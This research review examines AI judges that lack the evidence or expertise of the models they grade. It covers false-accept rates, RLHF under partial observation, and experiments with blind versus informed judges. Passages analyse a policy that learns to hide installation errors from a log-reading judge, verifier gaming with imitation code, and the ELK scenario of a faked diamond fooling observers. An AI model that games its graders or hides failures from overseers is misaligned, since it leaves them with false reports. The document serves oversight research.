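# When an AI judge perceives less than the model it grades

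## What it means for a judge to perceive less than the model it grades

AI developers increasingly use one AI model to grade the output of another. The grading model, called a judge, reads an answer, a summary or a record of actions and returns a score, a preference or a list of faults. Judges are faster and cheaper than human graders, and on many open-ended tasks their verdicts come close to human ones. But a judge often has less to work with than the model it grades. It may not receive the photograph, the source document or the state of the computer, or it may lack the specialist knowledge the task requires. The important measure is then how often the judge confidently passes wrong work, because nobody checks that work again.

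*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) takes an example from RAGTruth, a collection of AI assistants' answers based on retrieved passages, in which human annotators marked the errors. One user had asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. The annotators marked this reply as contradicting its source. A judge shown only the reply reported no error in any of three independent runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply, because the first passage put a second-floor addition at $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $400 to $500.

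The reply is well written and cautious, and it avoids guessing, which is right only if the passages don't mention price. The wording would be the same whether they did or not, so the judge can't determine from the reply which is the case. Kumar and colleagues call a judge without the passages a blind judge, and the same judge with the passages an informed judge.

### What the terms mean and what a verdict is for

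In the second-floor case, the assistant is the policy, or generator. This is the model whose outputs are graded, and it may later be trained on those grades. A judge is any model or person that grades an output. It is a reward model if its score feeds into the policy's training, and a verifier if it returns only pass or fail. A verifier does not have to be a language model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, also includes rules that match a final answer against a key and unit tests that run a program.

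*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists three main ways developers use judges' verdicts: to score and compare models, to filter machine-written training data, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. When a judge passes a wrong answer, the error inflates one score on a benchmark or adds a false example to a training set. In reinforcement learning the error has a wider effect, because the policy trains on its own graded outputs and shifts towards whatever scored well.

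A judge can err by passing a wrong output, a false accept, or by failing a right one, a false reject. These errors can do different amounts of harm in training, as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, shows. In GRPO, the policy writes several responses to a problem, and training raises or lowers the probability of each according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a hard problem. If all eight are wrong and the judge passes one, that response gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, so training strongly reinforces a mistake. If one response is right and the judge fails it along with the seven wrong ones, all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. On an easy problem, a false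 reject does harm by lowering the probability of a right response, but training still raises the probability of the other right responses.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the asymmetry between rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones by planting errors in an otherwise perfect verifier for multi-step decimal sums. When the verifier rejected right answers in one common format, the policy stopped using that format and took longer to reach about the same accuracy as with a clean verifier. When the verifier accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off below that of a policy trained with a clean verifier. When it accepted anything containing "python", the policy learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier.

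The result is weaker when the verifier's errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a small model to write programs under two faulty verifiers. The over-strict verifier failed 70% of correct programs and passed no incorrect ones, while the over-lenient one passed 70% of incorrect programs and failed no correct ones. The model solved 12.8% of validation problems at the first attempt before training, 16.0% after training with the over-strict verifier, and 14.6% after training with the over-lenient one. The gap between the two verifiers was a small 1.4 percentage points. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a grid of random error rates and concluded that the differences did not establish a general preference for either kind of error. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models against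 code tests with naturally occurring gaps and found that training did not amplify the errors the tests let through.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these findings by asking whether the policy can find an error that the judge accepts and produce it again. The second-floor reply is worrying by that standard, because a judge without the passages could accept "The passages do not say" as an answer to any question.

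### Four deficits

The second-floor judge never received some of the evidence the policy had. A judge that grades a software agent from its written log has the same problem. The log doesn't contain the files, database records or state of the screen, as You and colleagues point out, so a log that seems complete may not match what the agent left on the machine.

A judge that lacks expertise has a different problem, because it can read everything and still cannot tell right from wrong. For example, it may see the dose that a medical answer recommends but not know the current prescribing information. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a real case from law, in which three models from that year took the qualifying exam for the Polish National Board of Appeal. When another language model graded their answers, its grades diverged substantially from those of a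 committee of experienced board members and judges.

Weak perception and response anchoring are easiest to see with images. Suppose a photograph shows three boats, and the policy assumes there are four but otherwise reasons flawlessly. A judge that also counts four has weak perception, because it received the evidence and misread it. A judge that answers "three" when asked directly but still accepts the response shows response anchoring. It can read the picture, but when grading it relies on the policy's description.

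In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) used the direct question to diagnose judges' errors. They altered visual details such as colours, counts and positions in correct responses, left the reasoning intact, and checked whether judges still preferred the originals. When a judge failed, they classed the error as misreading if it could not answer the visual question on its own, and as anchoring if it could. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model, misreading accounted for errors on 14.0% of comparisons and anchoring for errors on 16.4%. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a purpose-built judge, the figures were 9.4% and 14.1%. The split is approximate, because a lucky guess on the direct question would make a misreading count as anchoring. Still, many of the errors seem to come from how these judges use an image they have read correctly.

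The distinctions matter because fixing the wrong deficit achieves little. A judge that lacks evidence has to be given the relevant passages or fetch them itself. Kumar and colleagues found that showing the judge the source helped more than using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much. A judge with weak perception needs a sharper image or has to be replaced with a model that sees better. Neither change helps a judge that anchors, because it can already read the image and has to change how it grades. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge to rank correct responses above copies with altered visual details, and its misreading errors fell to 6.7% of comparisons and its anchoring errors to 7.6%. A simpler approach is to have the judge solve the problem itself before it looks at the response. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*,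 tried this, along with instructions to be cautious, and found that the protection was limited and depended on the model.

Supplying expert knowledge can help a judge that lacks expertise. In *PRBench* (2025), experts wrote detailed grading criteria for professional tasks, and two of the three judge models using them agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. You et al. treat missing evidence and missing knowledge as a single limit because a judge that can search may recover either. That seems right for a dosage, which a judge can look up, but less convincing for the Polish exam, where the examined models could quote the legal norms and still failed to apply them to a dispute. Search would do little to help a judge with the same weakness.

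### A weaker judge that sees everything

These deficits differ from being less able than the policy. A written proof has every step on the page, and a reader who could never have found the proof may still notice a step that does not follow. *Cliff* (2026) reports something close to this in mathematics. Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B solved noticeably fewer problems than the strongest model tested but reliably located the first mistake in written solutions, in good agreement with human experts.

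Less able judges do miss visible mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives a word problem in which Sun City has 1,000 more than twice as many people as Roseville City, and Roseville City has 500 fewer than three times Willowdale's 2,000. The answer is 12,000. The policy calculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550, did not double it, misnamed the city and answered 1,550, and a weak judge accepted the result. The judge had everything it needed to catch the mistake, and a stronger model could have caught it from the same text. But a stronger model still couldn't tell from the second-floor reply alone what the passages contained.

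*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) makes a related distinction between judgment errors, which come from limited knowledge or reasoning, and judgment bias, which is a systematic sensitivity to features that have no bearing on quality. The Sun City verdict and missing expertise are both errors in this sense, while response anchoring is closer to bias. Missing evidence fits neither category, since there may be nothing wrong with the judge. The line between missing expertise and plain lack of ability is not sharp. A workable test is whether a patient reader with no special training could find the fault from the page alone.

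### Confident undetected errors

A missed error is most dangerous when nothing prompts a second look. In this report, a confident undetected error is an output that a judge accepts with high stated confidence, or that every judge on a panel accepts, even though it is wrong by a standard independent of the judge. That standard could be an answer key, a program or annotators who had the source.

Stated confidence is easy to record. Cai and colleagues had judges choose among "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" and "definitely correct". On that scale, a wrong answer counts as a confident error only if the judge rated it "definitely correct". The second-floor reply qualifies because three runs of the judge agreed, if three runs of one judge count as a panel. They make a poor panel, since all three lacked the same passages.

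Two different rates follow from the definition, and it is easy to confuse them:

- the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts with high confidence, P(accept and confident | wrong);
- the share of confident acceptances that are wrong, P(wrong | accept and confident).

If a model produces 1,000 outputs and 100 are wrong, a judge might confidently accept 30 of the wrong ones and 600 of the right ones. It has then confidently accepted 30% of all errors, which is the relevant figure for someone worried about what the judge misses. Fewer than 5% of its confident acceptances are wrong, and that figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular pass.

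The definition includes high confidence because people use confidence to decide what to recheck, even though it can be unreliable. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, compared a judge with exactly known truth and found that its stated confidence did not predict its actual error. Agreement between judges can also mislead, because judges tend to be wrong about the same things. In Kohli's (2026) *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges on a panel were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. The ten judges studied in Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's (2026) *Agreement Overstates Evidence* provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Lacking the same document gives judges another reason to make the same mistakes.

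### Measuring a judge

Three measurements recur in the experiments. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of faultless items it leaves alone, so guessing scores about 0.5. Agreement with humans is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Many papers convert it to Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

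A legal question-answering test in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) shows how these measures relate. A judge model and human raters both marked GPT-4o's answers. They agreed that 61.2% were correct and 27.1% were incorrect. The judge passed 0.9% that the humans failed, and failed 10.8% that the humans passed. Agreement is therefore 88.3%, and kappa is about 0.74. The judge's false-accept rate was about 3% (0.9% out of the 28% that the humans failed), and it failed 15% of the right answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.91. This judge tended to be too strict, while the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026) tended to be too lenient, with false accepts making up roughly 60 to 65% of their errors.

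Any one of these numbers can be misleading on its own. A judge that flags everything has a false-accept rate of zero but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5, and Kumar and colleagues found blind judges that flagged a great deal of correct text. Overall accuracy can hide the opposite fault, accepting too many answers. When Cai and colleagues attached plausible explanations to the answers being judged, the judges' rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Accuracy fell by less than two points on average, because the judges also accepted more right answers.

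All three measurements also need labels from outside the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against using internal-consistency statistics instead, which need no labels, because errors that cluster together can raise a consistency score. Getting labels is difficult in practice when the judge lacks evidence, because whoever supplies them must have seen that evidence. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) reach a similar position for training in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, where they argue that only outside audits, and not the verifier's own record, can reveal which of its acceptances were wrong.

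## Theory: what a judge cannot tell apart, and what training does with it

Suppose an assistant replies "The passages do not give a cost" to 100 different questions, and the reply is correct for 80 of them. A judge that sees only the replies gets the same input 100 times. It can accept them all and be right 80 times, reject them all and be right 20 times, or accept some and reject others and be right somewhere between 20 and 80 times on average. No rule can do better on average than accepting them all, because identical inputs give the judge no way to tell which replies are correct.

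The same reasoning gives a ceiling on any judge's accuracy. If X is everything the judge sees, then for each value of X some share of the outputs is right, and the judge does best by marking them all right when most are right and all wrong when most are wrong. Its highest possible accuracy is therefore the average, over all values of X, of the larger of P(right | X) and P(wrong | X). In the example, X has only one value, and the ceiling is 80%.

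Accuracy doesn't show which kind of errors a judge makes. The judge that reaches 80% accepts all 20 wrong replies, so its false-accept rate on this wording is 100%. If it rejects half the replies at random, it catches about 10 of the wrong ones but also rejects about 40 of the right ones. The accuracy ceiling alone doesn't make a judge overconfident, because a well-informed judge would report 80% confidence each time. Training the policy can make the judge overconfident by lowering the share of right replies below 80% while the judge stays the same.

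### Why further thought does not help

A judge cannot make up for missing evidence by reasoning for longer, rereading the reply or taking a majority vote over several runs. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. If the state of the world W affects the verdict V only through the judge's input X, then V cannot carry more information about W than X does. In symbols, I(W;V) ≤ I(W;X), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

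Kumar and colleagues turn this into a test of what a judge has to see. Two states of the world may look the same to a judge only if every output deserves the same verdict in both. The second-floor judge fails this test. The test still allows much of the source to be left out, since a judge doesn't need any part that never changes a verdict.

Choosing between two kinds of evidence is harder. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that source A is at least as good as source B for every decision exactly when B is a "garbling" of A, meaning that someone holding A could produce B by discarding or scrambling parts of it. The bare reply is a garbling of the reply plus its passages, so an ideal judge never does worse with the passages. But many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. A judge of a computer-using agent might receive the written log or a screenshot of the final state. Neither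 can be produced from the other, and which is better depends on the mistakes the agent makes.

*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) discusses pairs of sources in which one carries less information than the other, whatever the mix of cases, but is still better for some decisions. A long log can therefore be less useful to a judge than one well-chosen file.

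### Where the limit does not apply

The inequality assumes that the judge has no knowledge of its own, but a language model has some. It may have learned that building costs are widely published, and infer that three passages retrieved for a question about cost would probably mention a price. Kumar and colleagues treat such knowledge as a second, partial and unreliable channel from the world to the verdict. It helps most with general facts and hardly at all with private ones, such as what a customer's database contained this morning. X can also grow during judging, since a policy that quotes its source gives the judge something to check, as does an opposing debater.

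A judge may also have all the information it needs but lack the computational ability to use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. By the standard measure, they contain a lot of information about the sender's plans, but a reader without the key learns nothing. The paper defines a measure of information relative to what a reader can compute. By that measure, decrypting the messages creates information, which violates the data-processing inequality.

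Whether a mathematical proof or calculation is right depends only on what is on the page, so P(right | X) is either 0 or 1 and the ceiling on a judge's accuracy is 100%. Any shortfall comes from the judge's limited ability, and more time, a calculator or a stronger model can reduce it. Checking an answer may also take far less work than finding it. Few people could quickly find the factors of 8,051, but most can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm them.

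### Training on feedback from a judge that sees only part of the work

The accuracy ceiling describes a fixed set of outputs, but in training the policy changes its outputs in response to the judge. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns from their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The paper is about human judges, but the mathematics would be the same for a model judge.

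In their setup, the policy moves through a sequence of states s, which has a true value G(s), called the return. The judge sees only an observation O(s), such as a log. It forms a belief about which sequences could have produced that observation, and values the observation at the average return under that belief. Given two observations, it usually prefers the one it values more, and does so more reliably when the gap is larger. The training algorithm incorrectly treats these comparisons as if the judge had seen the full sequences. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns the judge's estimate of each sequence, G_obs(s), instead of the true return. The best policy maximises J, the average true return over the sequences the policy produces. Training instead maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, which measures how good the policy's behaviour looks to the judge.

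The two failures that Lang and colleagues define depend on two kinds of error. Overestimation is the average amount by which behaviour looks better than it is, counting zero whenever it doesn't, and underestimation is the reverse. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows

- deceptive inflation if it raises overestimation and also looks better;
- overjustification if it lowers underestimation but is truly worse.

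Their main theorem covers the case where the state fully determines the observations. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, overestimation minus underestimation equals J_obs − J. The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its J_obs − J is larger, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. A truly worse policy can look best only if the judge overrates it, relative to the truly best policy, by at least the difference in their true performance.

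"Deceptive" here describes an effect. The policy needs no intention to mislead, only a training signal that favours whatever produces the false belief.

### An installation that hides its errors

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The judge reads the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. The judge dislikes hidden failures, so they subtract 1 more.

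Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When a log mentions only the drivers, the judge thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of −5. It values such a log at the average, −2. A failure that the agent logs openly has a return of −4, and the judge sees it for what it is. So hiding a failure makes it truly worse, −5 instead of −4, and makes it look better, −2 instead of −4. Averaging successes and failures gives these values for the three sensible policies:

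| Policy | True value, J | How it looks, J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training picks the policy that hides errors. The judge overrates this policy by 1.5, which is deceptive inflation, even though it already gives even odds that there was a failure when the log is silent. With these rewards, the incentive to hide errors disappears only once the judge puts that probability above 5/6.

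A suspicious judge can also lead training to a worse policy. Suppose CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time and the judge is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The best policy is now to install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, but this leaves a silent log, which the judge values at −4.4. Training instead picks trying CUDA with open logging, which is worth −2.5 and which the judge also values at −2.5. This is overjustification, because the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

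In both versions, the judge's belief about silent logs stays fixed while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues prove that the problem would disappear if the judge knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, a condition they call unrealistic, because J_obs would then equal J. In the first version, a judge who knew that the agent always tries CUDA and suppresses errors would value a silent log at −5. It would then value hiding errors at 3.0, less than the 3.5 for open logging.

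A judge cannot always avoid this problem by expressing different preferences. In another of their examples, the best of three actions usually leads to a state that looks the same to the judge as the result of a worse action, and occasionally leads to a third state. Whatever value the judge's choices give to the two states that look alike, training does not specifically favor the best action.

### When the true reward is still recoverable

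The training algorithm in these examples doesn't account for the judge seeing only part of the work. An algorithm given the judge's beliefs could reinterpret the feedback, and Lang and colleagues work out how much it could infer about the true return. Each comparison depends only on averages of the true return under the judge's beliefs, so a false return function fits the feedback equally well if its differences from the true one cancel out in every such average. The feedback determines the true return, up to a constant, exactly when no difference that rewards on individual states could produce cancels out in this way.

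The CUDA example fails this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the judge considers the two cases equally likely, an algorithm could add 100 to the reward for success with suppression, subtract 100 from the reward for success without it, and still predict every comparison correctly. A policy trained on that reward would hide errors. The condition holds in a companion example about installing the Python library NumPy. There, the judge confuses only one pair of histories, and the other histories share enough states with that pair to determine the value of both.

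Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF picked a suboptimal policy. Knowing the judge's beliefs led to the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because the theory left the reward ambiguous. They also proved that, when the feedback does determine the return, small errors about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered return.

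In practice, nobody holds beliefs about complete histories of a computer's states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead use beliefs about features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment that they cite, people watching a video rewarded a hand because they thought it was holding a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. An algorithm that accounted for this mistake could credit the approval to grasping, which is what the people wanted. This approach also covers missing expertise, because a judge may read a whole proof and still hold a false belief about the feature "correct".

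The true return can then be recovered if the judge's beliefs about what it observes vary enough to isolate the value of every combination of features that can occur. The algorithm can use any list of features that can be translated linearly into the judge's features, so it doesn't need the judge's exact list. Lang and Forré suggest building such a list from the internal representations of large models, but their paper is theoretical and leaves the empirical work for later.

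Li and colleagues object that someone still has to specify the beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended language tasks. They add a monitor that reads the full record of what the agent did, and a verifier that checks the monitor's accusations and turns the supported ones into penalties. They prove that, with a perfect verifier, deception is not worthwhile if its expected penalty exceeds the extra overrating it gains. In the CUDA example the expected penalty is 1.5 per attempt, although anything above 1.0 would be enough to make open logging look better. The result still holds if the verifier makes modest errors. But the method relies on the monitor seeing evidence that the original judge missed, so it doesn't help when nobody has that evidence.

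### How a calibrated judge becomes overconfident

A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often outputs are correct. For example, of the outputs it rates 90% likely to be correct, 90% are. Calibration depends on the policy as well as the judge, so training the policy can destroy calibration even if the judge doesn't change. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

A policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 right. Some of its answers have a look, such as a precise figure followed by a named source that the judge cannot check. Of the 400 right answers, 360 have the look, and of the 600 wrong ones, 40 do. So 90% of the answers with the look are right, and the judge gives each of them a score of 90%. Of the 600 answers without the look, 40 are right, and the judge gives each of them about 7%. The judge's average score is 40%, which equals the policy's accuracy.

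Training now rewards the look, so the policy learns to give it to every answer. It learns nothing else and still gets 400 right. Among answers with the look, the share that are right falls from 90% to 40%, but the judge still gives each one 90%. Its average score therefore rises from 40% to 90%, and the number of wrong answers it scores at 90% rises from 40 to 600.

Bayes' rule shows what went wrong. If a is the share of all answers that are right, t the share of right answers with the look, and f the share of wrong answers with it, then

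P(right | look) = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f).

The look was good evidence because t was 13.5 times f. Once every answer has the look, t equals f, and the formula reduces to a, the policy's accuracy of 40%. A judge that could open the source would be protected, because two answers with the same look would no longer be the same input to it.

Selecting among answers can have a similar effect without any training, because picking the top score favours answers that the verifier overrates. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) found that when their verifier scored answers individually, those it gave 80–90% confidence were right 92% of the time. When they took the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, answers in the same confidence band were right only 78% of the time. Recalibrating for how the system selected or routed answers reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy to at most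 2.7 percentage points in 184 settings.

The corresponding remedy in training is to keep updating the judge. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the original policy's outputs gives inconsistent estimates for the changed policy. The paper's method periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to old examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

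It also matters which outputs people label for recalibration. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers a judge that overrates a kind of output the original model rarely writes. Labelled samples from the original model then miss the fault, and training pushes the model toward the overrated outputs. Samples from a model already optimised against the judge would expose the fault. If the judge instead underrates ordinary outputs, the optimised model avoids them, and its samples are the ones that miss the fault. The paper proposes a sampling method that covers both kinds of output. All these repairs still need labels from someone who has seen the source.

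A judge need not be overconfident. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a judge that gave calibrated probabilities without seeing the answer key. Over 25,600 samples per run, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual share of right answers by an average of about 7 percentage points, and the average reward it gave never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Training experiments are needed to show whether policies learn to exploit judges that perceive less than they do.

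### Asking the policy what it knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why it is difficult for a judge to get evidence it lacks by asking the policy that has it. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. The system's predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted video, and the system carries out the plan whose video they would rate highest. A plan that keeps the diamond safe and a plan that replaces it with a convincing fake can produce the same video, so people would rate them equally.

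The predictor, however, must in some way represent the swap, or it could not have predicted the video. So the developers add a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people know the answer. Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer. The two agree on every simple case, so training does not favor the translator, and if people mislabel a case, the simulator fits the data better. They disagree exactly when the video is misleading.

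Christiano and colleagues then try to distinguish the translator from other reporters by using better data. One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and label what actually happened. This rules out a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that draws every conclusion a person could draw from the video. Another idea is to have AI assistants teach people more about the world, including through debate. Even if that worked perfectly, the predictor might have learned facts in training that would be much harder to explain than to learn. A third idea is to give people the predictor's model of the world, but that model might contain nothing corresponding to "diamond". They conclude that data alone won't solve the problem in the worst case, and turn to ways of making training favour the translator.

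*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under judges of varying quality, tells the model how good each judge is, and then asks for the behaviour that would suit an ideal judge. It draws on evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find directions in a model's internal activity that track truth. The final step still depends on generalisation that may fail. No training example comes from the ideal judge, so the model could learn to imagine a slightly more perceptive human instead.

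### From the models to real systems

The accuracy ceiling is hard to calculate because it requires knowing the share of right answers among outputs that look identical to the judge, and real replies are almost never identical. Low scores from blind judges don't establish the ceiling either. Kumar and colleagues found that three judges without the source had balanced accuracies within 0.022 of one another, but they caution that this is a plateau among three models, not a proven limit. They had committed to 83 testable predictions before running their experiments, and they tested 81. Of those, 50 came out in the expected direction but only 32 met their numerical thresholds, and most of the quantitative predictions drawn from theory failed.

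Lang and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, a policy that reaches the exact optimum, and a judge that calculates expected values and never revises its beliefs about the policy. Real training stops before the exact optimum, and developers who notice a trick can change the judge. The CUDA simulation has seven states and an artificial judge, so its agreement with the theory confirms the algebra more than it predicts what a language model would learn. The theorem applies only when the policy that looks best to the judge is suboptimal, and it gives no estimate of how often that happens. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which the judge overrates a policy that is the best available, so overrating alone does not prove that a policy is suboptimal.

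Christiano and colleagues deliberately use a strict standard, rejecting a method if they can conceive of one way it could fail. They show that training on human answers could produce a human simulator, but leave open how likely a real network is to become one.

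## Experiments that withhold the source or the expertise from a text judge

An experimenter can measure how a missing source affects a judge's accuracy by running the same judge twice on the same outputs, once with the source and once without it. Kumar and colleagues did this on six public datasets, and used a seventh only for a related experiment on revising answers. Their main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they repeated the central tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.8. They kept the judge's instructions and the scoring the same and changed only the material the judge saw. The correct verdicts came from the datasets' human labels or, for one dataset, from a program.

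### The same judge with and without the source

LLM-AggreFact is a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues sampled 1,100 claims from its 11 component datasets. Judges that saw only the claim had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587, a little better than guessing. When the same judges also saw the document, they reached 0.775 to 0.795. The document helped on all 11 datasets.

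Gemini wrongly flagged 43% of supported claims without the document and 15% with it. Given its balanced accuracies of 0.575 and 0.795, its false-accept rate (the share of unsupported claims it passed) must have been about 42% without the document and about 26% with it. The document therefore prevented more than a third of the false accepts.

RAGTruth, the source of the second-floor example, sets a harder task because the judge has to quote the faulty words. The judge's F1 score combines precision, the share of quoted text that annotators had marked as wrong, with recall, the share of marked text that the judge quoted. On 300 answers, the best blind judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.217. Gemini, a mid-tier model and the cheapest of the three, scored 0.336 with the passages. Opus did better than Gemini when it had the passages too, scoring 0.476. Showing the blind judges the user's question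 changed their scores by less than 0.02.

Giving the judge the source made little difference on some tasks. It raised balanced accuracy from 0.614 to 0.639 on a set of dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. The gain on the summaries was apparently small because the judge could not make use of such long sources. On translations from English into German and Russian, the judge found 7 to 11 percentage points fewer errors when it had the English original. Kumar and colleagues had expected the benefit to depend on where the evidence for an error lies, and they sorted 49 categories of error on that basis before scoring. With the source, the judge found 21 percentage points more of the errors whose evidence lay entirely outside the output, and 10 points fewer of those whose evidence lay entirely within it. The two translation sets account for part of this pattern, but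 it remains when they are excluded.

The comparison is less realistic on IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The source withheld there was the instruction itself, and few deployed judges lack the whole task. The blind judge saw only a response and a list of the kinds of requirement that might apply, and it found 38% of the violations, compared with 78% when it had the instruction. LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth are closer to the usual case, in which a judge lacks a document that the policy had.

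### Whether a blind judge accuses or accepts

The blind judges in these experiments erred largely by flagging too much. On RAGTruth answers with no errors, they flagged 73–80% of the text, while informed judges flagged 25–57%. The same thing happened on FRANK, a set of news summaries in which annotators labelled each sentence. Without the article, Gemini flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769, although its false-accept rate also rose, from about 7% to 16%.

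The number of errors a blind judge misses depends on what counts as finding one. Kumar and colleagues tried two rules on 562 marked errors from RAGTruth. Under the first, a small language model decided whether a complaint identified the marked error, and the blind judge found 65% of the errors and the informed judge 91%. The second counted an error as found if the judge quoted the marked words, whatever its complaint, and the figures were 95% and 92%. A judge that objects to most of an answer will eventually quote the faulty part, so the first rule is closer to what a user needs. No person checked the small model's decisions, but a second model agreed with at least 92% of them on this dataset. The results on LLM-AggreFact don't depend on either rule.

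Two features of the setup encouraged complaints. The judges had a list of error types to look for, and on the datasets where they described errors in their own words, a complaint counted if it appeared in any of three runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports the opposite tendency when judges rate a response as a whole. Twelve judge models scored responses to 5,000 prompts without reference answers, and the scores bunched near the top of the scale. Missing evidence limits how well a judge can tell right from wrong, but the wording of its task seems to determine whether it tends to report false errors or miss real ones. Undetected errors are therefore more likely when a judge gives an overall rating than when it looks for specific errors.

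False accusations do harm if a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues found that revising answers to satisfy a blind judge left them worse on two of three datasets. When they added a detector for contradictions within the answer, complaints about error-free answers fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per answer, but the share of real errors found also fell, from 65% to 30%, because the errors contradicted the source rather than other parts of the answer.

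### How much of the source a judge needs

The finer results deserve less confidence than the contrast between blind and informed judges. Kumar and colleagues, who work at the company Hosho, missed their thresholds on most predictions, and the predictions that held were mostly broad contrasts like this one. They recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm the dates. The experiments on the amount and form of the source used one judge and one dataset, and most ran once.

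In one experiment, the judge received only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the errors in 166 RAGTruth answers, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source, and made slightly more false complaints (3.73 per error-free answer, up from 3.36). Kumar and colleagues conclude that about a tenth of the source provides almost all the information the judge needs. The reverse test only partly supports this, because a judge given everything except those sentences still found 87% of the errors, though its false complaints nearly tripled. The nearest sentences seem to matter most for recognizing correct claims.

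The judge also did better when it had to cite its evidence. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by only half a point. But asking the judge to restate the source before grading lowered its balanced accuracy on long summaries from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were largely faithful.

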